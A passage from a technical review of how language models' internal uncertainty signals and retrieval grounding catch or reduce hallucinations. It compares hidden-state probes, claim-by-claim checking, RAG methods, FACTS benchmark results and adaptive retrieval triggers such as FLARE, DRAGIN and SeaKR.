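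On the full test sets, the models' own states gave little or no advantage. Ashuach and colleagues suspected that this was because the models tend to fail on the same questions. Both models were right or both were wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematical ones. A probe that predicts whether Gemma can answer a question will therefore usually be right about Llama too.

The researchers then tested the same probes only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong. On factual questions, a model's own states now had an advantage of about 5% across every combination of model and dataset. In mathematics there was still no advantage. This difference would make sense if the private part of the signal reflects whether a model retrieved a stored fact, since models store different facts, while the difficulty of a calculation is much the same for all of them.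 The advantage also grew in the layers where retrieval takes place.

This is good evidence that a small part of the signal is specific to the model, but the size of the advantage depends on which questions are used. Suppose Llama answers a question correctly and Gemma does not. A probe that reads Gemma's states picks up signs of Gemma's failure, which are misleading about Llama. Using only questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong therefore puts the outside probe at its greatest disadvantage. In ordinary use, where the models mostly agree, a developer would notice little difference between the probes. If the model-specific signal reflects retrieval, it also has the weakness that Cheang and colleagues describe, since a model can retrieve a false association as smoothly as a fact.

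An outside model can also locate errors within a text. In *External Observers May See More Clearly*, Gupta and Buscaldi (2026) trained classifiers to find the token at which a hallucination begins, using the hidden states of either the model that wrote the text or another model reading it. When Gemma 2, with two billion parameters, read text by the slightly smaller SmolLM2, the classifier using Gemma's states had an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.471, compared with 0.362 for the one using SmolLM2's own. This measure is high when a detector finds most of the errors and few of its alarms are false. A random detector would score 0.024 here, the share of tokens at which a hallucination begins.

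Gemma's advantage might only mean that it is the better model, so the researchers also tested a model smaller than the one that wrote the answers. They ran Mistral-7B's answers from RAGTruth through SmolLM2, which has 1.7 billion parameters. With the best classifier for each, SmolLM2's states scored 0.242 and Mistral's own scored 0.221, compared with 0.005 for random guessing.

That lead is too small to show that an observing model's states are better for detecting hallucinations than those of the model that wrote the text. The test text contained only 57 tokens at which a hallucination began, the researchers ran the experiment once, and two simpler classifiers did better with Mistral's own states. It is safer to conclude that the two sources were about equally useful. This may be because invented details tend to start at names, dates and numbers. A classifier could do much better than chance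 by learning which kinds of token are risky, and it could learn that from any competent model's states.

Even a signal found only in a model's own states would not be self-knowledge in the everyday sense, because the model may be unable to use or report it. This appeared to be the case when Ji and colleagues asked Llama2 whether it could answer their queries. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) studies how states and reports are connected by inserting a representation into a model's activations and then asking the model about its own state. This method can show that an internal change causes a change in the report, but the paper cautions that it is unclear how the results apply under natural conditions.

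Experiments on features for known and unknown names give the clearest evidence that models themselves use these signals, but those features respond to familiarity, which is only loosely related to truth.

For catching errors, it matters little which model's knowledge a probe reads. If an outside model's hidden states work about as well, a developer could use a small open model to check text from a company that doesn't give access to its model's internals. Gupta and Buscaldi tested this only on question answering, with text from models of at most seven billion parameters, so it is unclear whether a small model could check text from a much more capable one.

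## The case for grounding answers in retrieved sources

A detector that reads hidden states can indicate that an answer is probably wrong, but it doesn't supply the right one. DeepSeek-V3 gave three wrong dates for Kalai's birthday. A perfect uncertainty signal would have led it to abstain, but to answer correctly it needed a source with the date, such as a web page. Supporters of retrieval grounding are mainly concerned with cases like this, in which the model lacks the information, so no probe could recover it.

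A source can also show that a confident answer is false. If a model names Sydney as Australia's capital every time, uncertainty signals miss the error, but a passage that names Canberra contradicts the answer. A short biography would likewise correct a model that associates Obama's birth with Chicago.

The third advantage is that a reader can inspect a source. If a system reports a 30% chance of error, the reader can't tell what the doubt is about or whether it is reasonable. With a link to an encyclopedia entry, the reader can see who wrote it and when, and compare its wording with the answer. All three advantages depend on the system finding a good source and using it correctly.

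### Checking an answer claim by claim

One answer can mix true and false statements, so a system has to check them separately. Pesaranghader and Li give the example of a model that correctly recommends refusing a mortgage but cites an income-to-loan limit of 0.7 when the real limit is 0.6. A check of the final decision alone would miss the mistake. Checking claim by claim takes four steps:

1. Split the answer into claims, each of which states one fact and makes sense on its own.
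2. Search for evidence about each claim.
3. Judge whether the evidence supports the claim, contradicts it or does not cover it. A language model usually makes this judgement.
4. Keep the supported claims and correct the contradicted ones. For claims that the evidence does not cover, search again, label them as unverified or remove them.

Suppose a model writes: "Canberra is the capital of Australia. Parliament moved there from Sydney, and an American architect designed the city." These two sentences contain three claims. The system replaces "there" and "the city" with "Canberra", because a search for the original words would not find much. Suppose that all three searches return the same passage: "Australia's parliament met in Melbourne until 1927, when it moved to Canberra, the national capital." The results are then:

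| Claim | Evidence in the passage | Verdict | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra is the capital of Australia | Canberra is the national capital | Supported | Keep |
| Parliament moved to Canberra from Sydney | Parliament met in Melbourne before the move | Contradicted | Change "Sydney" to "Melbourne" |
| An American architect designed Canberra | None | Not covered | Search again or remove |

The claim about the architect is true. Walter Burley Griffin, an American, designed the city, and a second search would probably find this. A system that stops after one search and removes every unsupported claim would delete it. A strict check therefore reduces errors but also removes some correct content.

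Every step can fail. If the system reduces the second claim to "Parliament moved to Canberra", the passage supports it and the mistake about Sydney stays in the answer. The judge can also be wrong. In *The FACTS Leaderboard*, Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) tested an automatic judge that checked answers to questions about images for contradictions, mainly against a list of facts written by people. The judge caught 78% of the contradictions that human annotators had marked, and 63% of the contradictions it flagged were real. Comparing two short texts should be easier, but the result shows why a system shouldn't treat a model's judgment as final.

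### Accuracy with and without retrieval

Retrieval helps most when the model lacks the information and a search can find it. Nguyen, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *URAG*, measured this with Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, on eight multiple-choice tasks. They compared the model without retrieval to eight retrieval methods, including:

- Naive RAG, which adds the ten documents that best match the question to the prompt
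- Fusion, which rewrites the question in several ways, searches with each version, and favours documents that rank highly in several of the results
- HyDE, which has the model write an imaginary passage that answers the question, then searches for real documents similar to it
- FiD, which encodes each passage separately and combines them as it writes the answer.

The share of correct answers was:

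| Task | No retrieval | Naive RAG | Fusion | HyDE | FiD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact (scientific claims) | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.42 |
| DialFact (claims in conversations) | 0.47 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.35 |
| HealthVer (medical claims) | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.37 |
| CRAG (general questions) | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.31 |
| NewsSum (news summaries) | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.26 |
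| OlympiadBench (mathematics) | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| LCA (descriptions of code changes) | 0.21 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.21 |
| ODEX (missing lines of code) | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.28 |

Retrieval helped on one of the two code tasks, LCA, and slightly lowered the score on the other, ODEX. In LCA, the model has to choose the right description of a change to a particular software project, and without retrieval it did little better than guessing. In ODEX, it has to complete a short function in Python, a very common programming language, and it already got 88% right without retrieval.

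The large gains on SciFact and DialFact come partly from how the questions are worded. The model has to say whether the evidence supports a claim, refutes it or is insufficient, which it can't know without seeing the evidence. CRAG's questions are closer to the ones people ask a chatbot. Naive RAG raised accuracy on them by 13 points, but the model still got about a third wrong.

FiD did worse than the model without retrieval on seven tasks and equally badly on LCA. However, FiD uses T5, a less capable model, in place of Llama, so the comparison is not good evidence that retrieval made answers worse.

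Average accuracy also hides right answers that retrieval turned into wrong ones. Nguyen and colleagues separated the questions Llama had answered correctly without retrieval from those it had missed. On CRAG, Naive RAG correctly answered 82% of the questions Llama had gotten right and 50% of those it had missed. Out of every 100 questions, Llama alone got 55 right. With retrieval, about 10 of those became wrong, and about 22 of the other 45 became right.

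On NewsSum, the same calculation gives about 13 right answers lost and 14 gained per 100 questions, although accuracy hardly changed. Some of these changes are luck, because a model that gets 36% right on four-option questions must have guessed many of its right answers, and guesses can easily change when the prompt does.

Irrelevant documents can eliminate the benefit of retrieval. Nguyen and colleagues added ten random documents to the ten that each method had retrieved. Fusion's accuracy fell from 0.82 to 0.22 on LCA, and Naive RAG's fell from 0.72 to 0.47 on DialFact. Both results are about the same as without retrieval. ODEX scores barely changed, because the model didn't need the documents.

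This experiment may exaggerate how easily irrelevant text distracts the model. Fusion cuts off the retrieved text at 4,000 tokens, so the random documents may have pushed the useful ones out of the prompt. Retrieving more documents in the normal way had a milder effect. When Fusion retrieved 500 documents instead of ten, its accuracy fell from 0.82 to 0.68 on LCA and rose from 0.66 to 0.68 on CRAG.

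### Uncertainty with and without retrieval

Nguyen and colleagues also measured how much retrieval reduced the model's uncertainty. They used conformal prediction, which gives a set of possible answers instead of a single one and aims to include the right answer at a chosen rate, here 90%. They averaged the results of two versions of the method. The simpler version uses questions with known answers to find a threshold that the right option's probability meets 90% of the time. For a new question, the set includes every option whose probability meets that threshold. If the threshold is 0.15 and the model gives four options probabilities of 0.6, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.05, the set contains the first two. A smaller set means less uncertainty, as long as the sets still include the right answer about 90% of the time.

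Averaged over the eight tasks, the sets contained 2.9 options without retrieval and 2.4 with Naive RAG or Fusion. On SciFact, which has three options, Naive RAG reduced the average from 2.59 to 1.94. On HealthVer, whose medical questions also have three options, Naive RAG raised accuracy by nine points, but the average set size stayed almost unchanged at 2.65 because the model usually still could not rule out the wrong answers.

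Set size also depends on how a method combines its documents. REPLUG runs the model separately with each document and averages the probabilities. Its accuracy was close to Fusion's, but its sets contained 3.4 options on average, more than the model's sets without retrieval. When a document doesn't contain the answer, the model spreads probability fairly evenly across the options, and including those probabilities in the average makes the final result look uncertain.

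The paper reports that more accurate retrieval methods tend to have lower uncertainty, with a correlation of −0.76 across the eight methods. Most of this correlation comes from FiD, which had both the lowest accuracy and the largest sets. Without FiD, the correlation calculated from the same figures is only −0.33, so a developer choosing among the other methods can't assume that the one with the smallest sets is the most accurate.

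### Errors that remain with search

Models much more capable than Llama-3.1-8B still make mistakes when they can search the web. Cheng and colleagues at Google tested such models on 1,884 difficult questions in the FACTS Search benchmark. One question is which of the films written by the creator of *The Sopranos* came out first. To answer it, a model has to identify the creator, find a list of his films and compare their release dates. All the models used the same search engine, with no limit on the number of searches.

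The researchers removed questions that Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of Google's smaller models, could answer without search. They also had three people check that each reference answer was correct, that no other answer was possible, and that the answer was unlikely to change within five years. Another Gemini model graded the responses as correct, incorrect or not attempted. The table shows the results for six of the models, with the wrong answers calculated as the remainder:

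| Model | Correct | Not attempted | Wrong | Correct when attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83.8% | 4.4% | 11.8% | 87.6% |
| GPT-5 | 77.7% | 9.1% | 13.2% | 85.5% |
| Grok 4 | 75.3% | 5.4% | 19.3% | 79.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73.2% | 16.9% | 9.9% | 88.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 65.0% | 26.9% | 8.1% | 88.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 62.4% | 13.0% | 24.6% | 71.7% |

Gemini 3 Pro had the most correct answers, but Claude Opus 4.1 had the fewest wrong ones because it declined to answer more than a quarter of the questions. Which model is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does compared with no answer. The questions are deliberately hard, so error rates in ordinary use are probably lower. The scores also don't show whether a model failed to find the right page or misused what it found.

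The scores also don't measure how much search helped. Google has a similar benchmark for answers from memory, FACTS Parametric, but it uses different questions, so subtracting one score from the other would be misleading. The one direct comparison comes from the development of the search benchmark, when the researchers made some questions harder by replacing a name with a description, such as "Yoko Ono's spouse" for John Lennon. Gemini models available at the time answered 30% of these questions correctly without search and 38% with it.

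FACTS Grounding tests whether a model can write a long response based only on a document it is given. The documents are up to 32,000 tokens long and cover subjects such as law, medicine and finance. *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) reports that the benchmark has 1,719 examples and that in its first version three language models judged the responses in two phases. They decided first whether a response was eligible for grading and then whether the document supported it, so a response could fail without containing an unsupported claim.

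In the second version of FACTS Grounding, which uses the same examples but new judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 74%, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro about 69%, and Claude Opus 4.5 62%. A model that is good at finding facts is not always good at keeping to a document. OpenAI's o3 scored 75% on FACTS Search but only 36% on Grounding, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 20 points higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro on Search but 5 points lower on Grounding.

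By late March 2026, the best scores were only slightly higher. In a newsletter, Doroshenko listed GPT-5.2 as leading Grounding with 76% and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview as leading Search with 86%. More recent models may do better. Both benchmarks use single requests, so they don't measure errors that a model carries from one turn of a conversation to the next.

### Passages without enough information

Some errors occur because the retrieved passages are on the right subject but don't contain the answer. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) separated these cases from those where the context was sufficient. They call context sufficient if someone could give a plausible answer using only the information in it. For the question "What country does Ali live in?", the context "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took a train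 from Paris to Marseille makes it sufficient.

A system can apply this test before it answers, since the test does not require the correct answer. Gemini 1.5 Pro's labels matched human judgements of sufficiency on 93% of 115 examples. Joren and colleagues then used the model to label three common question sets. It labelled the context sufficient for 77% of the questions in FreshQA, where people had selected the web pages. It did so for only 45% in Musique, where each question combines two to four facts, even though the benchmark supplies the passages. A low score on Musique may therefore be due as much to the passages as to the model being tested.

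Four of the models they tested gave these results on the 115 examples that people had labelled:

| Model | Wrong, sufficient context | Wrong, insufficient context | Declined, insufficient context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.2% | 36.5% | 53.8% |
| GPT-4o | 12.7% | 15.4% | 61.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 14.3% | 40.4% | 50.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 25.4% | 34.6% | 55.8% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet made two mistakes on the 63 questions with sufficient context and 19 on the 52 without. For this model, better retrieval would prevent most errors. Gemma 2 got a quarter of the questions wrong even when the answer was available, so it would also need to use the retrieved text more accurately. These are 2024 models and the sample is small, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current systems.

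Retrieval can also make a model less willing to admit that it doesn't know. In one comparison, Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84% of questions without retrieval and 52% with it, while Gemini 1.5 Pro went from 100% to 19%. That is an improvement if the new answers are correct, but many were not. Results for a smaller model, Mistral 7B, on Musique show what happened to the answers:

| | Correct | Declined | Wrong |
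|---|---|---|---|
| Without retrieval | 6.6% | 29.8% | 63.6% |
| With retrieval | 28.8% | 11.8% | 59.4% |

Retrieval made correct answers more than four times as common, but wrong answers fell by only four percentage points. Most of the gain came from questions the model would otherwise have declined to answer. On HotpotQA, another set of questions that combine several facts, retrieval reduced wrong answers much more, from 60% to 44%. Developers who want fewer errors have to measure wrong answers directly, because accuracy can rise a lot while the error rate barely changes.

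Joren and colleagues argue against refusing whenever the context is insufficient, because leading models still answered 35–62% of such questions correctly. The models sometimes had learned the answer in training, supplied a missing step or guessed correctly on a yes-or-no question. The rate was only 8–23% on the examples that people had labelled, so the number of correct answers lost by refusing would depend heavily on the questions.

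The researchers instead trained a simple classifier to predict errors from the sufficiency of the context and the model's self-reported confidence. The system then declines the questions with the highest predicted risk of error. Among the questions it answered, the share answered correctly was up to 10 percentage points higher than when using confidence alone. For Gemini 1.5 Pro on HotpotQA, the gain was over 5 points when the system answered about 70% of the questions. For Gemma 2 on Musique, there was no gain because the classifier gave no weight to context sufficiency.

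Training the model itself to decline worked badly. Joren and colleagues replaced a fifth of Mistral's training answers with "I don't know". In one version, they did this only where the context was insufficient. On Musique, the trained models declined about 2% of questions or fewer, and their share of wrong answers rose from 59% to about 75%. A separate check is also easier to adjust, since a developer can change its threshold without retraining the model.

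### False, outdated and misread sources

A false source can pass every check described so far. If a web page names Sydney as the capital of Australia, the page counts as sufficient context under Joren and colleagues' definition, which deliberately allows for wrong answers. A claim-by-claim check would also find that the page supports "Sydney". A system can reduce this risk by preferring reliable publishers or requiring several sources to agree, although sources that copied from one another provide little extra evidence.

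Measuring the model's own confidence may not help when uncertainty comes from unreliable tools or changing environments. Lin and colleagues argue that this uncertainty lies outside the model, so it cannot be estimated by examining the model.

Outdated sources are a common form of this problem. In Pesaranghader and Li's example about the Bank of Canada, a retrieved rate of 5.00% shows that the model's figure of 4.25% is outdated. But if the rate had since fallen to 4.25% and the retrieved page were a year old, the same check would flag a correct answer and replace it with a wrong one. Comparing the dates of sources helps with interest rates, laws and office-holders. FACTS Search hardly tests this problem, because it excludes questions whose answers are likely to change soon.

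A model can also misread a good source. Joren and colleagues found that some errors made with sufficient context occurred because the model failed to combine facts from different passages or do the necessary arithmetic. In other cases, the model may have read the source correctly, but the source differed from the benchmark's reference answer. Nguyen and colleagues describe a subtler mistake. Asked whether pregnant women can drink coffee, a system retrieves one document that calls coffee safe and another that warns against drinking too much. If the model relies on the first, its answer has a source but leaves out the warning. A claim-by-claim check could miss this because it examines only what the answer contains.

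Finally, a citation may not support the sentence it follows. An answer could state that parliament moved to Canberra from Sydney and link to the passage that names Melbourne. Or it could correctly give the date as 9 May 1927 but cite a passage that contains only the year. To find such errors, a system has to compare each claim with the passage cited for it, since the claim might be supported by a different passage. FACTS Search grades only the final answer, so a correct answer would pass even if its citation didn't support it. A reader can discover the problem by opening the link, but may otherwise trust the answer more because the link is there.

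## The case for letting internal uncertainty decide when to retrieve

Supporters of adaptive retrieval propose using uncertainty signals to detect gaps in a model's knowledge and retrieval to fill them. Searching only when the model is uncertain saves work and avoids some cases where retrieval would turn a right answer into a wrong one. For example, the system would search if the model gave a different date each time it was asked for someone's birthday, but could skip the search if the model confidently named Canberra as Australia's capital.

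*RetrievalQA* (2024) describes the basic rule, which is to compute a score and retrieve if it reaches a threshold. The score does not have to come from the model. *AQA* (2024) traces adaptive retrieval to a 2023 system by Mallen and colleagues that searched only when a question was about an obscure person or thing. Later methods mostly try to measure what knowledge a particular model lacks.

### Four triggers

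Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Active Retrieval Augmented Generation*, introduced FLARE, which uses the probabilities of the tokens in a drafted sentence:

1. The model drafts its next sentence without searching.
2. If every token has a probability above a threshold, the system keeps the sentence.
3. Otherwise, the system turns the draft into a search query. It either deletes the uncertain words or has a language model write a question about them.
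4. The model rewrites the sentence using the retrieved documents and moves on to the next one.

Suppose the model drafts "Joe Biden attended the University of Pennsylvania" and gives the name of the university a low probability. Biden went to the University of Delaware, so a search for the whole draft could return pages about the wrong university. Searching for the question "Which university did Joe Biden attend?" instead avoids this. FLARE decides when to search from the probabilities of the model's output tokens, and researchers tested it on a GPT-3.5 model available to them only through an API. A single improbable token triggers a search, even if the model is only unsure how to phrase the sentence.

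DRAGIN tries to reduce such false alarms. It ignores very common words, such as "the", and combines token probabilities with attention weights (Marina, Ivanov and colleagues, 2025, *LLM-Independent Adaptive RAG*). Its trigger therefore uses both an output signal and an internal one. An uncertain token counts for more if later tokens attend to it strongly, so an uncertain name at the start of a sentence about that person matters more than an uncertain adjective. DRAGIN also uses attention to choose the words of its search query.

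*SeaKR* (Yao, Qi and colleagues, 2024) uses an internal signal, the agreement of hidden states across samples, to decide when to search. The model generates 20 versions of its next reasoning step, and SeaKR records the middle-layer hidden state at the end of each. It then computes a score from the similarities between these states, much like the EigenScore. The score is high when the states differ, and SeaKR searches if it is above −6.

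SeaKR also uses the score to choose among the passages it retrieves. In one example, the model was asked whether Alejandro Jodorowsky or Philip Saville lived longer, and it gave a wrong birthday for Jodorowsky. The score was −4.4, so SeaKR searched. The search engine's top result was about the funding of a film and left the score at −4.37. The next result contained the right birthday and lowered the score to −4.91, so SeaKR used that one, though the score was still well above the level that triggers a search.

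Adaptive-RAG uses a separate, fairly small language model as a classifier, trained to predict from the question alone whether it needs no search, one search or several. "What is the capital of Australia?" might need none, while a question about the birthplace of the architect who designed the capital might need several. The classifier has no information about how the main model responds to the question, so its signal is neither internal nor output-side.

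### Accuracy with a trigger

*Adaptive Retrieval without Self-Knowledge?* (Moskvoretskii, Lysyuk and colleagues, 2025) compared eight published adaptive retrieval systems and 27 general measures of uncertainty, all on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It used 500 questions from each of six datasets. Natural Questions, SQuAD and TriviaQA contain single-hop questions, which usually need one fact. 2WikiMultiHopQA, HotpotQA and Musique contain multi-hop questions, which combine several. An answer counted as right if it contained the reference answer.

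For the general measures, the model first answered without any documents. A classifier trained on other questions then used the uncertainty score to decide whether the system should search once and answer again. The table includes two of these triggers, one that uses the highest token entropy in the answer and one that compares the wording of several sampled answers. It also includes IRCoT, which has no uncertainty trigger and searches after each reasoning step until the model reaches an answer. The figures for the ideal trigger, which searches only when the model's own answer is wrong, come from Marina and colleagues.

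| Method | Natural Questions | SQuAD | TriviaQA | 2Wiki | HotpotQA | Musique |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 0.446 | 0.176 | 0.636 | 0.318 | 0.286 | 0.106 |
| One search every time | 0.496 | 0.312 | 0.610 | 0.374 | 0.410 | 0.100 |
| Highest token entropy | 0.506 | 0.312 | 0.650 | 0.376 | 0.414 | 0.100 |
| Similarity of samples | 0.512 | 0.318 | 0.646 | 0.376 | 0.410 | 0.100 |
| FLARE | 0.450 | 0.238 | 0.648 | 0.424 | 0.372 | 0.090 |
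| DRAGIN | 0.480 | 0.298 | 0.666 | 0.456 | 0.430 | 0.134 |
| SeaKR | 0.406 | 0.268 | 0.656 | 0.398 | 0.424 | 0.118 |
| Adaptive-RAG | 0.496 | 0.286 | 0.628 | 0.454 | 0.414 | 0.140 |
| IRCoT | 0.478 | 0.268 | 0.608 | 0.454 | 0.438 | 0.138 |
| Ideal trigger | 0.608 | 0.360 | 0.736 | 0.500 | 0.460 | 0.164 |

The clearest support for adaptive retrieval comes from TriviaQA, where searching every time made the model less accurate than never searching. The entropy trigger did better than either while searching for only 22% of the questions. On Natural Questions, searching every time helped, but the similarity trigger did slightly better while searching for 58% of the questions.

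The gains in accuracy are small. The entropy trigger beats no retrieval on TriviaQA by seven questions out of 500, and the similarity trigger beats constant retrieval on Natural Questions by eight. The paper gives a standard deviation of about 0.02 for these scores, which is larger than either lead. The researchers also reported the best of several classifiers they tried for each uncertainty measure, which favours the triggers. The reduction in searches is much larger and doesn't depend on a few questions.

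### The gap to an ideal trigger

On TriviaQA, the model answered about 64 of every 100 questions correctly without retrieval. With an ideal trigger, it would keep all of these and gain another 10 by searching, for a total of 74. Retrieving for every question should gain the same 10, but the model then got only 61 right, so retrieval must have turned about 13 right answers into wrong ones. By the same calculation, retrieval on Natural Questions gained about 16 answers and lost about 11. An accurate trigger could therefore be valuable even if searches took no time or money.

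Existing triggers achieve only a small part of the possible gain over always or never searching. The entropy trigger on TriviaQA and the similarity trigger on Natural Questions each closed 14% of the gap between the better fixed policy and the ideal. The better fixed policy was never to search on TriviaQA and always to search on Natural Questions.

Confident errors account for some of the rest. On about 17% of TriviaQA questions, the entropy trigger skipped the search although the model's own answer was wrong. Searching would probably have corrected only some of these answers, since retrieval led to a correct answer on just 27% of the questions the model got wrong without it. Even with the ideal trigger, 26% of the answers were wrong. Better search results could therefore improve accuracy more than a better trigger.

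### Multi-hop questions

On the three multi-hop datasets, the leading entropy and sampling triggers led to a search on 90–100% of the questions. Searching was often the right decision, because the model alone got 68–89% of these questions wrong. But the triggers avoided few searches, and accuracy was about the same as with constant retrieval.

On Musique, retrieval did not improve accuracy, which was 0.106 without it and 0.100 with it, probably because a single search for the original question rarely finds the intermediate facts. To find the birthplace of the architect who designed Australia's capital, for example, a system must first identify the city and then the architect. The trigger can correctly detect that the model lacks these facts, but one search may not supply them.

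DRAGIN and Adaptive-RAG did better on 2Wiki and Musique because they can search more than once. Their triggers don't seem to explain the gain, since IRCoT, which searches at every step, did about as well on both sets and had the highest accuracy on HotpotQA. On 2Wiki, DRAGIN searched less often than IRCoT (an average of 2.9 times per question compared with 4.4) but ran the model more often (5.8 times compared with 4.4).

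### How well the signals detect missing knowledge

Accuracy depends on the search engine and the prompts as well as the trigger. Moskvoretskii and colleagues therefore also tested the signals separately, measuring how well each one separated questions the model got wrong without retrieval from those it got right. The AUROCs were:

| Signal | Natural Questions | SQuAD | TriviaQA | 2Wiki | HotpotQA | Musique |
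|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeaKR | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Average token entropy | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| DRAGIN | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| FLARE | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Adaptive-RAG | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.64 |

SeaKR had the best AUROC in this table on all three single-hop sets, which is good evidence that hidden states contain information about missing knowledge. On 2Wiki it did worse than chance, so it tended to be more uncertain about questions the model could answer than about those it couldn't. The researchers suggest that hidden states reveal less about complex questions. SeaKR also measures uncertainty one reasoning step at a time, which may not match whether the final answer is right.

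Although SeaKR's score ranked questions well, SeaKR searched for every single-hop question, including the 64% of TriviaQA questions that the model could answer alone. Its threshold probably didn't suit the newer model, because the comparison kept each method's original settings and Yao and colleagues had chosen −6 for the older Llama-2. Anyone who uses such a trigger with a different model needs some labelled questions to reset the threshold.

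DRAGIN had the highest accuracy of the tested methods on TriviaQA, but its uncertainty signal was close to chance at detecting missing knowledge. It searched at least once for every question and about twice on average. Its accuracy must therefore come from other parts of the system, such as how it writes queries or how the model uses the results.

### Whether the signal has to be internal

Yao and colleagues prefer hidden states to token probabilities because, like Chen and colleagues, they think some of the information in the hidden states is lost in the output. In their own tests with Llama-2-7B, SeaKR scored higher than DRAGIN on all six datasets, measured by F1, which here is the word overlap between an answer and the reference. SeaKR scored 36.0 to DRAGIN's 30.0 on 2Wiki, and 63.1 to 62.3 on TriviaQA.

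To find out where the gain came from, they replaced one part of SeaKR at a time and measured the loss in F1, using 500 questions from each of three datasets:

| Change | 2Wiki | HotpotQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use output entropy in place of hidden states | −1.8 | −0.6 | −1.3 |
| Ask the model whether it knows enough | −3.9 | −0.8 | −1.9 |
| Search at every step | −2.1 | −0.5 | −0.3 |
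| Use the search engine's top passage | −2.8 | −1.5 | −1.1 |

Hidden states did better than entropy in every comparison, but by less than two points. Deciding when to search also contributed little, and less than choosing among the retrieved passages. Much of SeaKR's lead over DRAGIN therefore comes from what it does after the search. The lead was less consistent with Llama-3.1, where DRAGIN had the higher F1 on 2Wiki and SeaKR on HotpotQA.

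Other internal signals did worse in the comparison of 35 methods. Three methods measured how unusual a model's hidden states were compared with those from training examples. They searched for every question in Natural Questions but for at most 8% of questions in TriviaQA, so each had in effect learned a fixed policy for each dataset instead of distinguishing between its questions. Moskvoretskii and colleagues also found that internal signals were the most sensitive to the choice of classifier and the hardest to apply to new data.

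A retrieval trigger may not need information from the model. Marina and colleagues, from the same research group, used the same model and datasets but trained classifiers on external information, such as how often people view the Wikipedia pages for names in the question. On TriviaQA, a classifier that used only the type of question triggered retrieval for 29% of questions and gave an accuracy of 0.640, compared with 0.650 for the entropy trigger. On Natural Questions, a classifier based on popularity gave 0.498, compared with 0.512 for the best uncertainty trigger. These classifiers can make their decision before the model runs.

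The results are similar partly because all these triggers stay close to a fixed policy. The popularity trigger, for example, searched for 92% of the questions in Natural Questions and 15% of those in TriviaQA. Still, the results fit Ji and colleagues' finding that a probe on one model's hidden states can predict another model's errors. Much of what a trigger detects seems to be how obscure or difficult a question is, which a system can estimate without access to the model.

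### Fewer searches but more model calls

A trigger saves time only if checking for uncertainty takes less work than searching. The entropy trigger adds little computation because it uses the probabilities from an answer the model has already written. On TriviaQA it averaged 1.2 model calls per question, one for the first answer and another whenever it searched, compared with 10 to 15 for SeaKR. Yao and colleagues point out that a system can generate SeaKR's 20 samples in parallel, which shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the computation.

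Triggers that compare sampled answers require more computation than the comparison of 35 methods suggests. Its counts for these triggers equal one call for the first answer plus one for each search, so they appear to leave out the extra samples.

Dhole (2025), in *To Retrieve or Not to Retrieve?*, tested sampling-based retrieval triggers on answers that take several steps to write. The experiments used an older GPT-3 model and questions from 2Wiki. As in FLARE, the model drafts each sentence first, but disagreement among several sampled responses, an output-side signal, triggers retrieval. One version measures how many words the responses share, and another, called eccentricity, measures how far they lie from their common centre.

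In a first run on 25 questions, the triggers seemed to improve the answers while saving searches. F1 was 0.552 with constant retrieval and 0.605 with the eccentricity trigger, which needed about half as many searches. But the trigger's result covered only 22 of the questions, and the advantage disappeared when Dhole repeated the test three times on 75 questions:

| Method | Searches per question | Average F1 |
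|---|---|---|
| Constant retrieval | 4.6 | 0.581 |
| Eccentricity | 2.2 | 0.561 |
| Shared words | 1.9 | 0.524 |

The eccentricity trigger again halved the number of searches, but lowered F1 by 0.02. Its F1 ranged from 0.525 to 0.594 across three runs, so the true loss could be larger or close to zero. Dhole concludes that constant retrieval may be preferable when searches are quick and inexpensive, since the trigger requires several extra responses from the model. Searching a company's own files may take a fraction of a second, so a sampling trigger would probably take more time than it saves. It makes more sense when each search is slow or expensive, for example because it involves several rounds of ranking or a paid service.

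### Experts that indicate missing knowledge

Mixture-of-experts models offer an internal trigger that requires less computation, because the router's choice of experts is available as soon as the model has processed the question. Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling and Consulting Core Experts in Retrieval-Augmented MoE-based LLMs*, looked for experts whose activation indicates whether the model can answer without retrieval. Their method, unlike router entropy, depends on which experts the router selects.

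The method compares two groups of questions, those the model answers correctly without retrieval and those it gets wrong. For each expert in each layer, the researchers calculate how often the router selects it at the last token of the prompt, and subtract the rate for wrong answers from the rate for right ones. To classify a new question, they add up these differences for all the experts that it activates:

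score = Σ (selection rate for right answers − selection rate for wrong answers), over the activated experts

Suppose the router selects expert A for 60% of the questions the model gets right and 30% of those it gets wrong, a difference of 0.3. It selects expert B for 20% of the questions the model gets right and 45% of those it gets wrong, a difference of −0.25. A question that activates both experts has a score of 0.05, the sum of the two differences, which suggests that the model can answer it. A question that activates only B has a score of −0.25, so the system searches.

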